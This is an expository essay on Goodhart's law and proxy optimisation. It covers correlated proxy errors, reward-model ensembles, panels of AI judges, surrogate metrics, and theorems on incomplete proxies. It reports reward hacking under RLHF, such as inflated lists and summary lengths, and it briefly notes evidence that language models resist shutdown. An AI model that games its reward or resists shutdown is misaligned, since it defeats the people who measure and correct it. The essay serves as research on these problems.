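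In Laidlaw and colleagues' terms, withholding the drug is the base policy, V is a correlated proxy with r of about 0.21, and giving the drug to everyone is reward hacking. The theorem doesn't apply, because the base policy never gives the drug. If the base policy instead gave it to a random half of the patients, treating everyone would have a divergence of only 1. But r would be about 0.10 and the proxy gain 0.44 standard deviations, so the theorem would still give no guarantee. With half the patients treated at random, doctors could see the harm directly from a record of who survived, because in medicine they can eventually observe U.

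## Several proxies that share errors

When nobody can ever observe U, people often check one proxy against another or combine several into one score. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining proxies could weaken Goodhart's law, but they leave the method for future work. The benefit depends mainly on how far the proxies share errors.

### What agreement between two proxies shows

Suppose a university trusts citation counts, V₁, because they have a correlation of 0.7 with research quality. It then finds that press coverage, V₂, has a correlation of 0.7 with citations. It might conclude that press coverage also tracks quality. But if a is the correlation of V₁ with U and b is the correlation of V₁ with V₂, the correlation of V₂ with U can lie anywhere in the range

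ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With a = b = 0.7, the range is −0.02 to 1. The formula comes from treating correlations as cosines of angles, as in the previous section. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45.6°, so V₂ can be as far as 91.1° from U, and the cosine of 91.1° is −0.02. The lowest possible correlation between V₂ and U is 0.62 if a and b are both 0.9, and −0.5 if they are both 0.5.

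An ordinary case can fall near the bottom of the range. If quality and fame are unrelated, citations reflect both equally, and press coverage reflects only fame, then citations have a correlation of 0.71 with both quality and press coverage, but press coverage has no correlation with quality.

### Averaging proxies with correlated errors

Suppose n proxies are in the same units as U, every error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρₑ. The error of their average, ē, is the sum of the errors divided by n. The variance of that sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρₑσ². Dividing by n² gives

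Var(ē) = σ²/n + ρₑσ² (n − 1)/n.

As n grows, the first term goes to zero but the second approaches ρₑσ². In the next table, Var(U) = σ² = 1, U and the errors are normal, and the errors are independent of U. The slope is again the expected rise in U for each unit of the score.

| Proxies averaged | Error variance | Slope | Correlation with U | Average U of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.88 |
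| Ten, independent errors | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 2.54 |
| Ten, error correlation 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 2.14 |
| Unlimited, error correlation 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 2.18 |

Ten proxies with an error correlation of 0.5 are only as good as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never makes them better than two independent ones. In general, n proxies with error correlation ρₑ have an *effective number* of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρₑ), which never exceeds 1/ρₑ.

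Disagreement between the proxies does not reliably indicate the error of their average. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that the variance among the n scores of one option is on average σ²(1 − ρₑ)(n − 1)/n. For ten proxies with σ² = 1 and ρₑ = 0.1, this is 0.81, and the error variance of their average is 0.19. If ρₑ is 0.9, the variance among the scores falls to 0.09, but the error variance of their average rises to 0.91.

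### What three measures can identify

Data on one proxy can't separate the variance of U from that of the error, but data on three proxies can if their errors are unrelated. The proxies may even be in different units. Let

Vᵢ = λᵢ(U + eᵢ),

where the positive number λᵢ converts units of U into units of Vᵢ, and the errors are independent of U and of each other. The covariance of V₁ and V₂ is then λ₁λ₂Var(U), because unrelated errors add nothing to it. Combining the three covariances gives

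Cov(V₁, V₂) × Cov(V₁, V₃) / Cov(V₂, V₃) = λ₁²Var(U).

This is the part of the variance of V₁ that comes from U, and dividing it by Var(V₁) gives the squared correlation between V₁ and U. Suppose V₁ has a correlation of 0.6 with V₂ and 0.5 with V₃, and V₂ and V₃ have a correlation of 0.4. The squared correlation between V₁ and U is then 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75, so the correlation is 0.87. An analyst can compute this without observing U for any option.

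The method measures whatever the three proxies have in common. If citations, downloads and press coverage all reflect fame, it treats fame as part of U. Suppose U is quality, quality and fame are uncorrelated with variance 1 each, and each proxy is their sum plus independent noise of variance 2. Every pair of proxies then has a correlation of 0.5, so the method gives each proxy a correlation of 0.71 with U, but the true correlation is 0.5. The same data would arise if all three proxies measured only fame and had no relation to quality.

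An error that only two proxies share can make the third seem less correlated with U than it is. Suppose three proxies each have a true correlation of 0.63 with U, but V₁ and V₂ share an error that has the same variance as U and makes up two thirds of the error variance of each. The method then estimates a correlation with U of 0.89 for V₁ and V₂ but only 0.45 for V₃. An analyst who weighted the proxies by these estimates would favour the two that share an error.

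Afrin and Shihab prove that more data of the same kind can't separate U from an error that all the proxies share. Adding any function h of the options to U and subtracting it from every proxy's error leaves every score unchanged, so the scores fit both versions of U equally well. To tell the versions apart, the analyst needs an outside measurement of U or an assumption about the errors.

Estimating each proxy's error by subtracting an imperfect expert rating creates a further problem, because the noise in that rating enters every estimate and looks just like an error that the proxies share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two such ratings and taking the covariance between the errors estimated from the first and those estimated from the second. The noise drops out if the two ratings' errors are independent of each other and of the proxies' errors. They consider this independence most believable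 when the ratings come from different mechanisms, such as an exact checking program and a separate AI judge.

### Averages, minimums and penalties for disagreement

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares averaging with two more cautious ways to combine the proxies in an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that score the same outputs. One takes the lowest score, and the other takes the average minus a multiple of the variance among the scores.

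In the following invented example, three reward models score four answers, and the penalty is half the variance.

| Answer | U | Scores | Average | Minimum | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Unusual but better | 8 | 3, 8, 13 | 8 | 3 | −0.3 |
| Fools one model | 2 | 2, 2, 23 | 9 | 2 | −40 |
| Fools all three | 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

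Among the first three answers, the one that a single model overrates has the highest average score, while the cautious rules select the ordinary answer. Without the overrated answer, averaging would select the better answer, but the cautious rules would still select the ordinary one. All three rules select the fourth answer once it is available. An error that adds the same amount to every model's score raises the average and the minimum by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged.

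The minimum is most useful when the errors are independent and heavy-tailed. Suppose each of five errors exceeds x with probability 1/x⁴ for any x above 1. The average error exceeds 10 in about one in a million options, usually because one error is very large. The minimum error exceeds 10 only if all five do, which happens in one in 10²⁰ options. If all five proxies have the same error, the average and the minimum both exceed 10 in one in 10,000 options.

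Taking the minimum also requires the scores to be on a common scale. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of one model's scores for that prompt doesn't affect how it compares the answers, but it can change which model gives the lowest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues dealt with this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by training each model to keep the sum of the two answers' scores close to zero.

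### Experiments with reward-model ensembles

Coste and colleagues used a *gold reward model*, a large scoring model that stood in for U, to label pairs of answers. They then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. The five used the same data and pretrained model, and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the data. The researchers also ran a version with a quarter of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement among human raters.

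Coste and colleagues then generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. With reward models of 44 million parameters, an ensemble raised the final gold score above a single model's by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when they selected by the ensemble's average score, but it did not fall under either cautious rule. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. They concluded that cautious ensembles can effectively counter over-optimisation.

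Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They trained on human preferences instead of labels from a gold model, and they varied how much of their training the reward models shared. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but two with different pretraining chose different answers from a set of 16 more than half the time.

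On a summarisation task, a larger reward model judged the selected summaries against those of the unoptimised model. At the largest size, summaries selected by a single reward model were judged better 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble of five reward models that shared their pretraining and 90% for an ensemble of five with separate pretraining. Averaging the ensemble's scores was usually the best way to combine them or close to it, while taking the minimum was generally worse than the other rules.

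Even the more diverse ensembles failed in some ways under reinforcement learning. After an assistant was trained to be helpful, roughly half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training a summarization model for quality doubled the length of its summaries, while training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes. The judge can share such errors too. A judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models detected less reward hacking than one that had never seen those data.

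*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem that fits both sets of results. Suppose a training process produces reward models at random, and a policy maximises the average of n of them minus a penalty for leaving the base policy. As n grows, the policy's true utility approaches that of a policy optimised for the mean reward of all the models the process could produce. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, though it can be very large at first if the penalty is weak. If the mean reward equals the true utility U, the models' errors average out as n grows. But if the process makes every model favour long summaries, the mean reward has the same bias, and adding models does not remove it.

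### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Developers also ask several language models to judge an output, then count their votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

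The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. With this correlation, a larger panel could not be worth more than 2.6. The majority was right on 72% of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

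Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also tried a standard method that estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone. Its accuracy on these items was 70.7%, slightly worse than a simple majority, which is what we would expect if it gives more weight to judges that share mistakes.

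The best single judge matched or beat the panel on all of Kohli's datasets, but this doesn't always happen. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product data for online shops and estimated that together they were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel still outperformed every member. Averaging equally accurate proxies helps even if their errors are correlated, as the earlier table shows, but it can dilute a proxy that is much better than the rest.

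Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, both accept one with probability

p₁p₂ + ρₑ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the joint error rate if the models' errors were independent. Across 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But when Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the joint error rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they used another method to read the same activity, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula helps explain these results. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation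 from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint error rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing each model's error rate to 15% at the original correlation lowers it to 6.8%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated. More accurate judges therefore make fewer mistakes, but they may also be less likely to catch each other's.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share at least one error. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs to calculate a guaranteed minimum rate of joint error. The check misses models that accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct answers.

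The same applies to a rubric, which splits a judgement into separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. If one model gives all the scores and is biased towards long answers, a long answer may score too highly on every quality.

### Choosing a proxy for a slow outcome

Online companies test a change by giving it to a random group of customers and comparing them with the others. The outcome they care about, such as long-term profit, may take too long to measure, so they look for a faster proxy. One common method is to choose the proxy for which the effects measured in many past experiments best matched those measured for the slow outcome.

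Both effects come from the same customers, however. If the treated group happens to contain more keen shoppers, clicks and profit both look better, whatever the change did. In an archive of experiments, therefore,

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors.

The last term can make a bad proxy look good. For example, customers who click more may also buy more, even though a misleading headline raises clicks and lowers purchases. Researchers at Netflix, Google and Booking have developed ways to remove this term.

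Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, asks whether removing the covariance added by sampling error helps a company choose between proxies. In an invented example, proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the outcome and proxy B has 0.8. Sampling error adds 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B, so the uncorrected figures are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the sampling terms exactly recovers the true covariances but shrinks the gap between the proxies from 0.8 to 0.2. The uncertainty from the limited number of experiments stays the same, so the company would need 16 times as many experiments to rank the proxies as reliably as it could with the uncorrected figures.

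The shared error helps here because it is larger for the better proxy. To test this in practice, Provenzano studied 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies on one consumer platform. He randomly split the customers in each experiment and measured the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on profit in the other. This makes the two sampling errors independent by design, whereas independence is only an assumption in the three-measure method. Ranking the candidates by the split-sample measure gave an order similar to ranking them by how strongly their sampling errors correlated with those of profit (rank correlation 0.65).

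In simulations based on these data, the uncorrected method ranked two candidates correctly 81.7% of the time. A method that removed the shared error and rescaled the result was correct 64.3% of the time. The best method corrected for noise in the proxy but kept the shared error, and it was correct 85.4% of the time. When Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulated world itself, the uncorrected method's accuracy fell to 60.2%, below that of most of the corrections.

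Tests on held-out real experiments gave a similar order, but no single difference was statistically significant. The result also depends on the platform studied, where only about a tenth of the variation in measured profit effects was real and 55 of the 69 candidates were combinations of the same 14 metrics. With enough experiments, removing the shared error gives the better ranking. If customers who click more also buy more, but most changes increase one and reduce the other, the shared error is misleading even when there are few experiments.

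A proxy can also be right overall but wrong for some groups of customers. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) scores proxies partly on how often this happens. In 80 simulated experiments, using the score led to the same proxies as using correlation alone, and decisions based on those proxies matched decisions based on the slow outcome about 98% of the time. This is weak evidence for either method, because the slow outcome improved in 79 of the 80 experiments, so approving every change would have worked just as well.

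### Optimisation seeks the errors that proxies share

Each proxy's error has a part h that all the proxies share and a separate part of its own. Averaging shrinks only the separate parts. With one proxy from the earlier table and an error correlation of 0.5, a score one unit above the mean reflects 0.50 of true utility, 0.25 of shared error and 0.25 of separate error. With the average of ten, the figures are 0.65, 0.32 and 0.03. The average reflects more true utility, but 91% of its error is shared, compared with half for the single proxy.

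Afrin and Shihab show that if the average score has normal errors with mean zero and variance v, the best-scoring of K options is overrated on average by at most √(2v ln K). For K = 1,000, this bound is 1.18 with ten independent proxies and 2.76 with ten whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. With the independent proxies, the bound would not reach 2.76 until the search covered about 3 × 10¹⁶ options. Adding more of the correlated proxies could not lower their bound for K = 1,000 below 2.63.

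This bound assumes light-tailed errors. If h is heavy-tailed and independent of a light-tailed U, Thomas and Kwa's result applies to h, and strict selection brings the average U of the selected options back to E[U], however many proxies there are. Penalising disagreement between proxies doesn't help, because it favours options on which the proxies agree, including those that all of them score too highly.

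Ordinary data may not show which options these are. In the preference data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, lists were about as common in rejected answers as in preferred ones. The reward models' shared bias toward lists became visible only after reinforcement learning had put lists in about half of the answers.

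## Proxies that leave out things that matter

Combining proxies does not protect a feature of the world that all of them ignore. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens to such a feature when an agent maximises V. Their model has no measurement noise or probabilities, so its results don't depend on tails or correlations. The harm occurs because resources are limited, and those the agent uses for the features in V are no longer available for the others.

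### Why the omitted features fall to their minimum

A state of the world in this model is a list of numbers, one for each *feature* that people care about. In one example, a company decides which posts to show its users, and the features are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each feature has a lower bound. U rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. V includes only some of the features and rises with each of those. The company can easily measure revenue, for instance, but well-being would be extremely hard to measure.

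Limited resources rule out some states. A cost function C assigns each state s a number, and s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0 and no feature is below its lower bound. C is continuous and strictly increasing in every feature. The agent moves through feasible states until V reaches its highest feasible value, but the model doesn't specify the agent's path.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles in some state, every feature omitted from V is at its lower bound there. If an omitted feature were still above its bound, the agent could lower it slightly without changing V and use the freed resources to increase a feature that V includes. The new state would be feasible and have a higher V, so the agent would not have settled in the first one.

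The proof doesn't use the assumption that U rises with every feature. Neth points out that the proof therefore also covers a proxy that people chose only because it correlates with what they want. If U = x, V = y and the two features compete for resources, maximising V drives x to its minimum, however strongly x and y were correlated beforehand.

### An example with two features

Neth's main example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, and neither can fall below 0. The feasible states are those with

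2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

True utility is U = x + y, where y is beauty. The proxy is V = x because beauty is hard to measure. The error is e = V − U = −y, so pushing y to its lower bound maximizes the error.

The best feasible state has x = y = 3.32, which gives a U of about 6.64. The state with the highest V has y = 0 and x = 4.25, so its U is about 4.25. Whether this is worse than doing nothing depends on the starting point. In the next table, the agent first raises x without changing y, then lowers y to raise x further once it reaches the resource limit.

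| Stage | Starting from (3, 3) | Starting from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | U = 6 | U = 4 |
| Resource limit | (3.58, 3), U = 6.58 | (4, 2), U = 6 |
| Highest V | (4.25, 0), U = 4.25 | (4.25, 0), U = 4.25 |

On either path, U rises and then falls, ending 1.75 below its value at the first start and 0.25 above its value at the second. At the limit, a small increase in x requires giving up 2^(x − y) times as much y. This ratio rises from 4 at (4, 2) to 19 as y approaches 0. From (4, 2) onwards, the agent gives up 2 units of y to gain a quarter of a unit of x.

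Neth defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best feasible U and the U that results from maximising the proxy, which is 2.40 here. Finding and maximising U itself would be worthwhile if doing so used up less utility than that. *Actual proxy loss* is the drop in U from the starting point, which is 1.75 for the first start and −0.25 (a gain) for the second. Both measures require U to be on an interval scale.

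### When the harm has no limit

The first theorem shows only where the omitted features end up. To show that the result is bad, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a *compactness* condition. For every level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must form a set that includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. So anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually either runs out of resources or pushes true utility below u. The set is defined without the lower bounds on the features.

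Their second theorem states that compactness holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. That is, for any incomplete proxy V and any level u, maximising V eventually brings U down to u or less if the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough.

The main step resembles the first proof. Because the set of affordable states with U of at least u is compact, one of them has the highest V. If the lower bound allows it, the agent can lower an omitted feature from its level in that state and spend the freed resources on an included one. This raises V above its value in any affordable state with U of at least u. Every affordable state that maximizes V must therefore have U below u.

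Neth's example satisfies compactness, so changing the lower bound of y shows the theorem at work.

| Lower bound of y | Highest V | U at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Moving the bound from 0 to −100 raises the highest V by less than 0.08 and lowers U by almost 100.

Diminishing returns can lead to compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as how much U rises per unit of resources put into that feature. Compactness follows if every feature's sensitivity falls towards zero as the feature grows, both U and C are sums of separate terms for each feature, and adding a unit of any feature always takes at least some fixed amount of resources.

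The example about ranking posts is less alarming than the theorem. Its U is the sum of the four features, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has every feature at 5, for a U of 20. If V counts only revenue and engagement, the agent raises each of these to 7.07 and diversity and well-being fall to 0, so U is 14.1. In the simulation, U rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting value, whichever two features V included. But a feature at −3 uses as many resources as a feature at 3, which breaks the rule that resource use rises with every feature. The agent therefore has no reason to push diversity or well-being below 0, and the harm is limited even if the lower bounds are very low.

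A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, thought the theorems prove less than they seem to. In the reviewer's paraphrase, the second theorem is that moving arbitrarily far can avoid unlimited harm only if it is possible to move arbitrarily far without unlimited harm. The reviewer added that the results depend heavily on the assumptions that U and C rise with every feature.

### Two objections to compactness

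Neth's first objection is that compactness is too weak to explain proxy failure. The theorem shows that maximising V would do harm if the lower bounds were low enough, but the actual bounds may not be. Compactness holds in the example that starts from (2, 2), but the agent ends up better off than it began because y can't fall below 0.

The second objection is that compactness is also too strong, because it rules out every U that has a floor. If U can never fall below some value u, then every affordable state has a U of at least u. The set in the definition is then the set of all affordable states, which extends downwards forever. But a limit to how bad things can get doesn't prevent proxy failure. Neth's example replaces x + y with

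U = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x + y))),

which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states exactly as before, so maximising V is still worse than staying at (3, 3). Compactness nevertheless fails. Neth adds that there are independent reasons to prefer utility functions with limits, because unlimited ones cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

Compactness can also fail when one proxy is dangerous and another is safe. Suppose U = x + 2y and x + y can't exceed 5. Trading x for y always raises U, so the set of states with high U is unbounded and compactness fails. Maximising V = y is harmless, since it also maximises U. But maximising V = x reduces U without limit as the lower bound of y falls. The second theorem covers all incomplete proxies at once, so when compactness fails, it doesn't establish whether a particular proxy is safe.

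### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements. Under *Minimal Balance*, every feasible state with the highest U has at least one omitted feature above its lower bound. Maximising V puts all the omitted features at their lower bounds, so it can't lead to a state with the highest U.

Neth supports this condition with an analogy to bargaining. If each feature were a person with a claim on the same resources, a reasonable bargain wouldn't leave everyone whom V ignores with nothing. The analogy makes the condition plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because an omitted feature may cost too much to be worth having. Neth gives an example in which U = x + 2y, neither feature can fall below 0, and

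2^(x + 3) + 2^y ≤ 20.

Here x uses so much of the available resources that the best feasible state has x = 0 and y = 3.58. Maximizing a proxy that counts only y leads to this state, even though the proxy leaves out x, which matters.

Even when Minimal Balance holds, maximising V may still lead to a better state than the starting one, as it does from (2, 2). *Actual Balance* rules this out by requiring that some omitted feature starts above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Maximising V drives that feature to its lower bound, so it must eventually make things worse than they were at the start.

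| | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) | What must be fixed about U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Holds | Holds | U up to a positive affine transformation |
| Minimal Balance | Holds | Holds | Which feasible states are best |
| Actual Balance | Holds | Fails | The order of the states |
| Result of maximising V | Loss | Gain | |

Actual Balance is the only condition of the three that separates the two starts.

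The last column matters when true utility has no known scale. Neth proves that compactness still holds after any positive affine transformation of U, but the function with values between 0 and 1 shows that some other increasing transformations break it. A change such as U³ doesn't, because it adds no lower bound. Actual Balance holds after any strictly increasing transformation, so a ranking of the states is enough, and Neth notes that the ranking can be incomplete. Minimal Balance requires even less, because it holds after any change to U that leaves the same feasible states at the top. Someone could therefore argue that maximising publication counts will harm a department's research without claiming that the sizes of differences in research quality are meaningful. They would only need to judge that papers with no significance at all, however numerous, would be worse than the papers the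 department writes now.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because little is left to prove once we know that maximising V removes a feature and that removing it is worse than the present. Its advantage is that people can sometimes judge whether removing a feature would be worse than the present without knowing anything about the agent. But they have to know which features V omits and compare the present with states nobody has seen. Neth's general reason for accepting the condition is that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, so people who can't measure everything that matters should avoid radical changes. This reason is less convincing when the present state is poor, as at (2, 2).

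### Are trade-offs unavoidable?

Commenters on internet forums have mostly objected to the cost function. One complained that the model leaves no room for pure efficiency gains. For example, someone who sleeps on the floor for no reason could move to a bed and be better off in every way, and two countries could negotiate and avoid a war. Such improvements seem impossible if each gain has a cost, as the model assumes.

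This objection is partly a matter of interpretation, as the commenter acknowledged. An agent that starts below the resource limit can improve every feature at once, for example by moving from (2, 2) to (3, 3), and sleeping on the floor could be such a starting state. However, the model does exclude features that help each other. Because C rises with every feature, less of y always leaves room for more of x. This is false if, say, x is a factory's output and y is the health of its workers. Suppose the factory can't produce more than 4y and x + y can't exceed 10. Output is then highest at x = 8 and y = 2. The workers' health doesn't fall to zero, but the factory protects it only as far as output requires.

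Another forum post argues that many of the things people value are linked in this way across the states that are easy to reach, and that only a very capable AI can increase some of them while sacrificing the rest. A slightly incomplete proxy may therefore be safe for a weak system but dangerous for a strong one. According to the post, AI systems become better both at separating the things people value and at learning what those things are, but it leaves open which ability will improve faster.

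The trade-offs are usually real, according to a post about a nail factory that Miguel commented on. If a change improves the number, size or strength of the nails without any drawback, everyone in the factory agrees to it at once. After a while, only changes with drawbacks remain, so making more nails means making them smaller or weaker. The harm need not be immediate, though. In Neth's two-feature example, the state (2, 4) is already at the resource limit and has a U of 6. An agent that maximises x from there first raises U to 6.64, because there was too little x to begin with, and then lowers it to 4.25.

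Miguel suggested a similar example in which x and y must lie on a circle, U is their sum and V is x. The post's author replied that it was unclear why anyone on the circle would consider x a good proxy. The choice makes sense if points inside the circle are also allowed, because raising x there without changing y always raises U. People can therefore learn to trust a proxy while resources are plentiful, and the harm begins when resources run short.

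### The turning point does not show in the proxy

A commenter on Armstrong's 2019 post illustrated this problem with two goods, x and y, that draw on the same resources. True utility is U = x + 2y, but the proxy is V = x. So far, y has always been 10 and x has varied between 1 and 4, so nobody has noticed that y matters. At present x is 2 and U is 22.

Raising x increases U at first, and U peaks at 30 when x reaches 10. But x and y come from a common pool, and their sum can't exceed 20, so each further unit of x takes a unit away from y and lowers U by 1. When x reaches 20, y is 0 and U is 20, which is lower than at the start.

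The turning point depends on the size of the pool and on how much y is worth.

| Limit on x + y | Value of one unit of y | U at the start | U is highest when | U at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 22 | x = 2 | 12 |
| 20 | 2 | 22 | x = 10 | 20 |
| 40 | 2 | 22 | x = 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 7 | x = 20 | 20 |

In the first row, the agent should not start. In the last, it should never stop, since x is worth more than the y it displaces. The proxy rises steadily in every row, so the agent can't use it to tell which row applies. The commenter concluded that the agent can't tell when to stop even if it knows that V omits exactly one feature, that U is a weighted sum, and that the two features share a limited pool. It also needs to know the size of the pool and the weights.

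Past data on U would not help much either. While y stayed at 10, U was always x + 20, so x had a correlation of 1 with U under ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee for correlated proxies doesn't apply, because the agent moves to states that ordinary behaviour never reached.

These examples assume that the agent leaves y alone until the pool is empty. The theorems allow any path, including one that destroys y immediately, and don't specify how long the agent takes. Neth regards this restriction to the long run as the most important limitation of the results. The agent may also lack the control needed to drive every omitted feature to its minimum, or unrelated events may keep pushing those features up, but Neth thinks it would be unwise to count on either.

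### What each remedy has to observe

Requiring only that an agent have coherent preferences doesn't help. Decision theory shows that such an agent acts as if it were maximising some utility function, and Neth points out that this function could be V. The remedies that might work all need information about U or the omitted features.

| Remedy | What someone must observe | What it achieves in the model |
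|---|---|---|
| Keep every omitted feature constant | The omitted features, or a reliable measure of side effects | Any rise in V is an equal rise in U |
| Keep changing the proxy to the most sensitive features | The state of the world and the sensitivity of every feature | U rises until the leading features are equally sensitive |
| Combine the two | All of the above | The agent approaches the best feasible state |
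| Stop when things get worse | Whether U is falling, and why | The decline ends |

The first remedy works because V can be a copy of U with the omitted features fixed at their current values, so V and U are equal as long as those features don't change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of features. A NeurIPS reviewer doubted that doing so would be desirable. If V ignores the height of a growing tree, the agent would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

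For the second remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let a person intervene at regular intervals to replace the proxy or switch the agent off. They first show that this doesn't help with the worst possible agent, which could destroy a huge amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in an included one, so the person would have to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an *efficient* agent, which reduces an omitted feature only as much as its gains in V require.

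Suppose the efficient agent in Neth's example has reached (4, 2). A small amount of resources now produces four times as much y as x, so the person changes the proxy from x to y. The agent moves back along the resource limit, and U rises until x and y are both 3.32. The person must then switch the agent off. If they react too late, the agent continues to (0, 4.25), where U is again only 4.25. The Alignment Newsletter calls it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even though the agent can reverse its moves.

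Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. At each step, V includes the most sensitive and the least sensitive features, and the agent holds all other features constant. Resources then move from where they do the least good to where they do the most, and the agent approaches the best feasible state.

For this remedy, someone has to know the sensitivities. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that computing them requires both U and C, and that anyone who had U could give it to the agent. Neth adds that people use proxies because they can't measure every feature. These objections are strong, but the remedy needs somewhat less than full knowledge of U. It is enough to know which features would bring the largest improvement near the current state, and by how much. A person may know that they now need sleep more than money without having a formula for a good life. This can work if U is laborious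 to measure but occasional checks are feasible. It can't work for a feature whose importance nobody has noticed, such as y in the pool example before it had ever changed.

Neth's own proposal, "chill optimization", requires the least information, since people need to know only whether U is rising or falling. They build the best proxy they can, let the agent maximise it, stop when U starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. The guarantee is weaker, because the process may never reach the best state, and if U falls from the beginning, people will end up slightly worse off than they started.

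It can be hard to tell even whether U is rising or falling. The effects of optimisation may arrive late, and in Neth's example a small delay matters because U falls from 6 to 4.9 as x rises from 4 to 4.2. A natural disaster may also lower U while optimising the proxy is still beneficial, in which case stopping would be a mistake. People must also be able to stop the agent. Neth mentions some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play, and considers making an agent stoppable easier than designing the right proxy for every state.

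The commenter who gave the pool example pointed out that noticing a decline requires access to U, or at least to a better proxy than V. A general impression of how things are going is itself a proxy, and it also omits things. People who rely on one can stop an agent that sacrifices something they would notice losing, but not one that sacrifices something missing from both V and their impression.

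## How much information about true utility a proxy must carry

A designer who knows that an agent will sacrifice whatever its proxy omits could try to write a more complete proxy. A 2026 model by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy gives one estimate of how much the designer would have to write. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent can't safely maximise a proxy that contains too little information about true utility, and they argue that the minimum is enormous. Their later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), revises part of the model.

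### Measuring a proxy in bits

In this model, U gives each outcome a number no higher than 1, and U itself is random. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues explain that this randomness represents how uncertain a designer who hasn't yet thought much is about which computer program would describe the designer's preferences. They assume that the designer could write that program given enough time, so the model doesn't cover people whose preferences have no definite content.

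The designer sends a message, a string of zeros and ones, and the proxy V can depend on the true utility U only through that message. The agent knows how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest average V.

*Mutual information*, written I(U; V), is the average reduction in uncertainty about U that comes from learning V:

I(U; V) = Σ P(u, v) log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v))].

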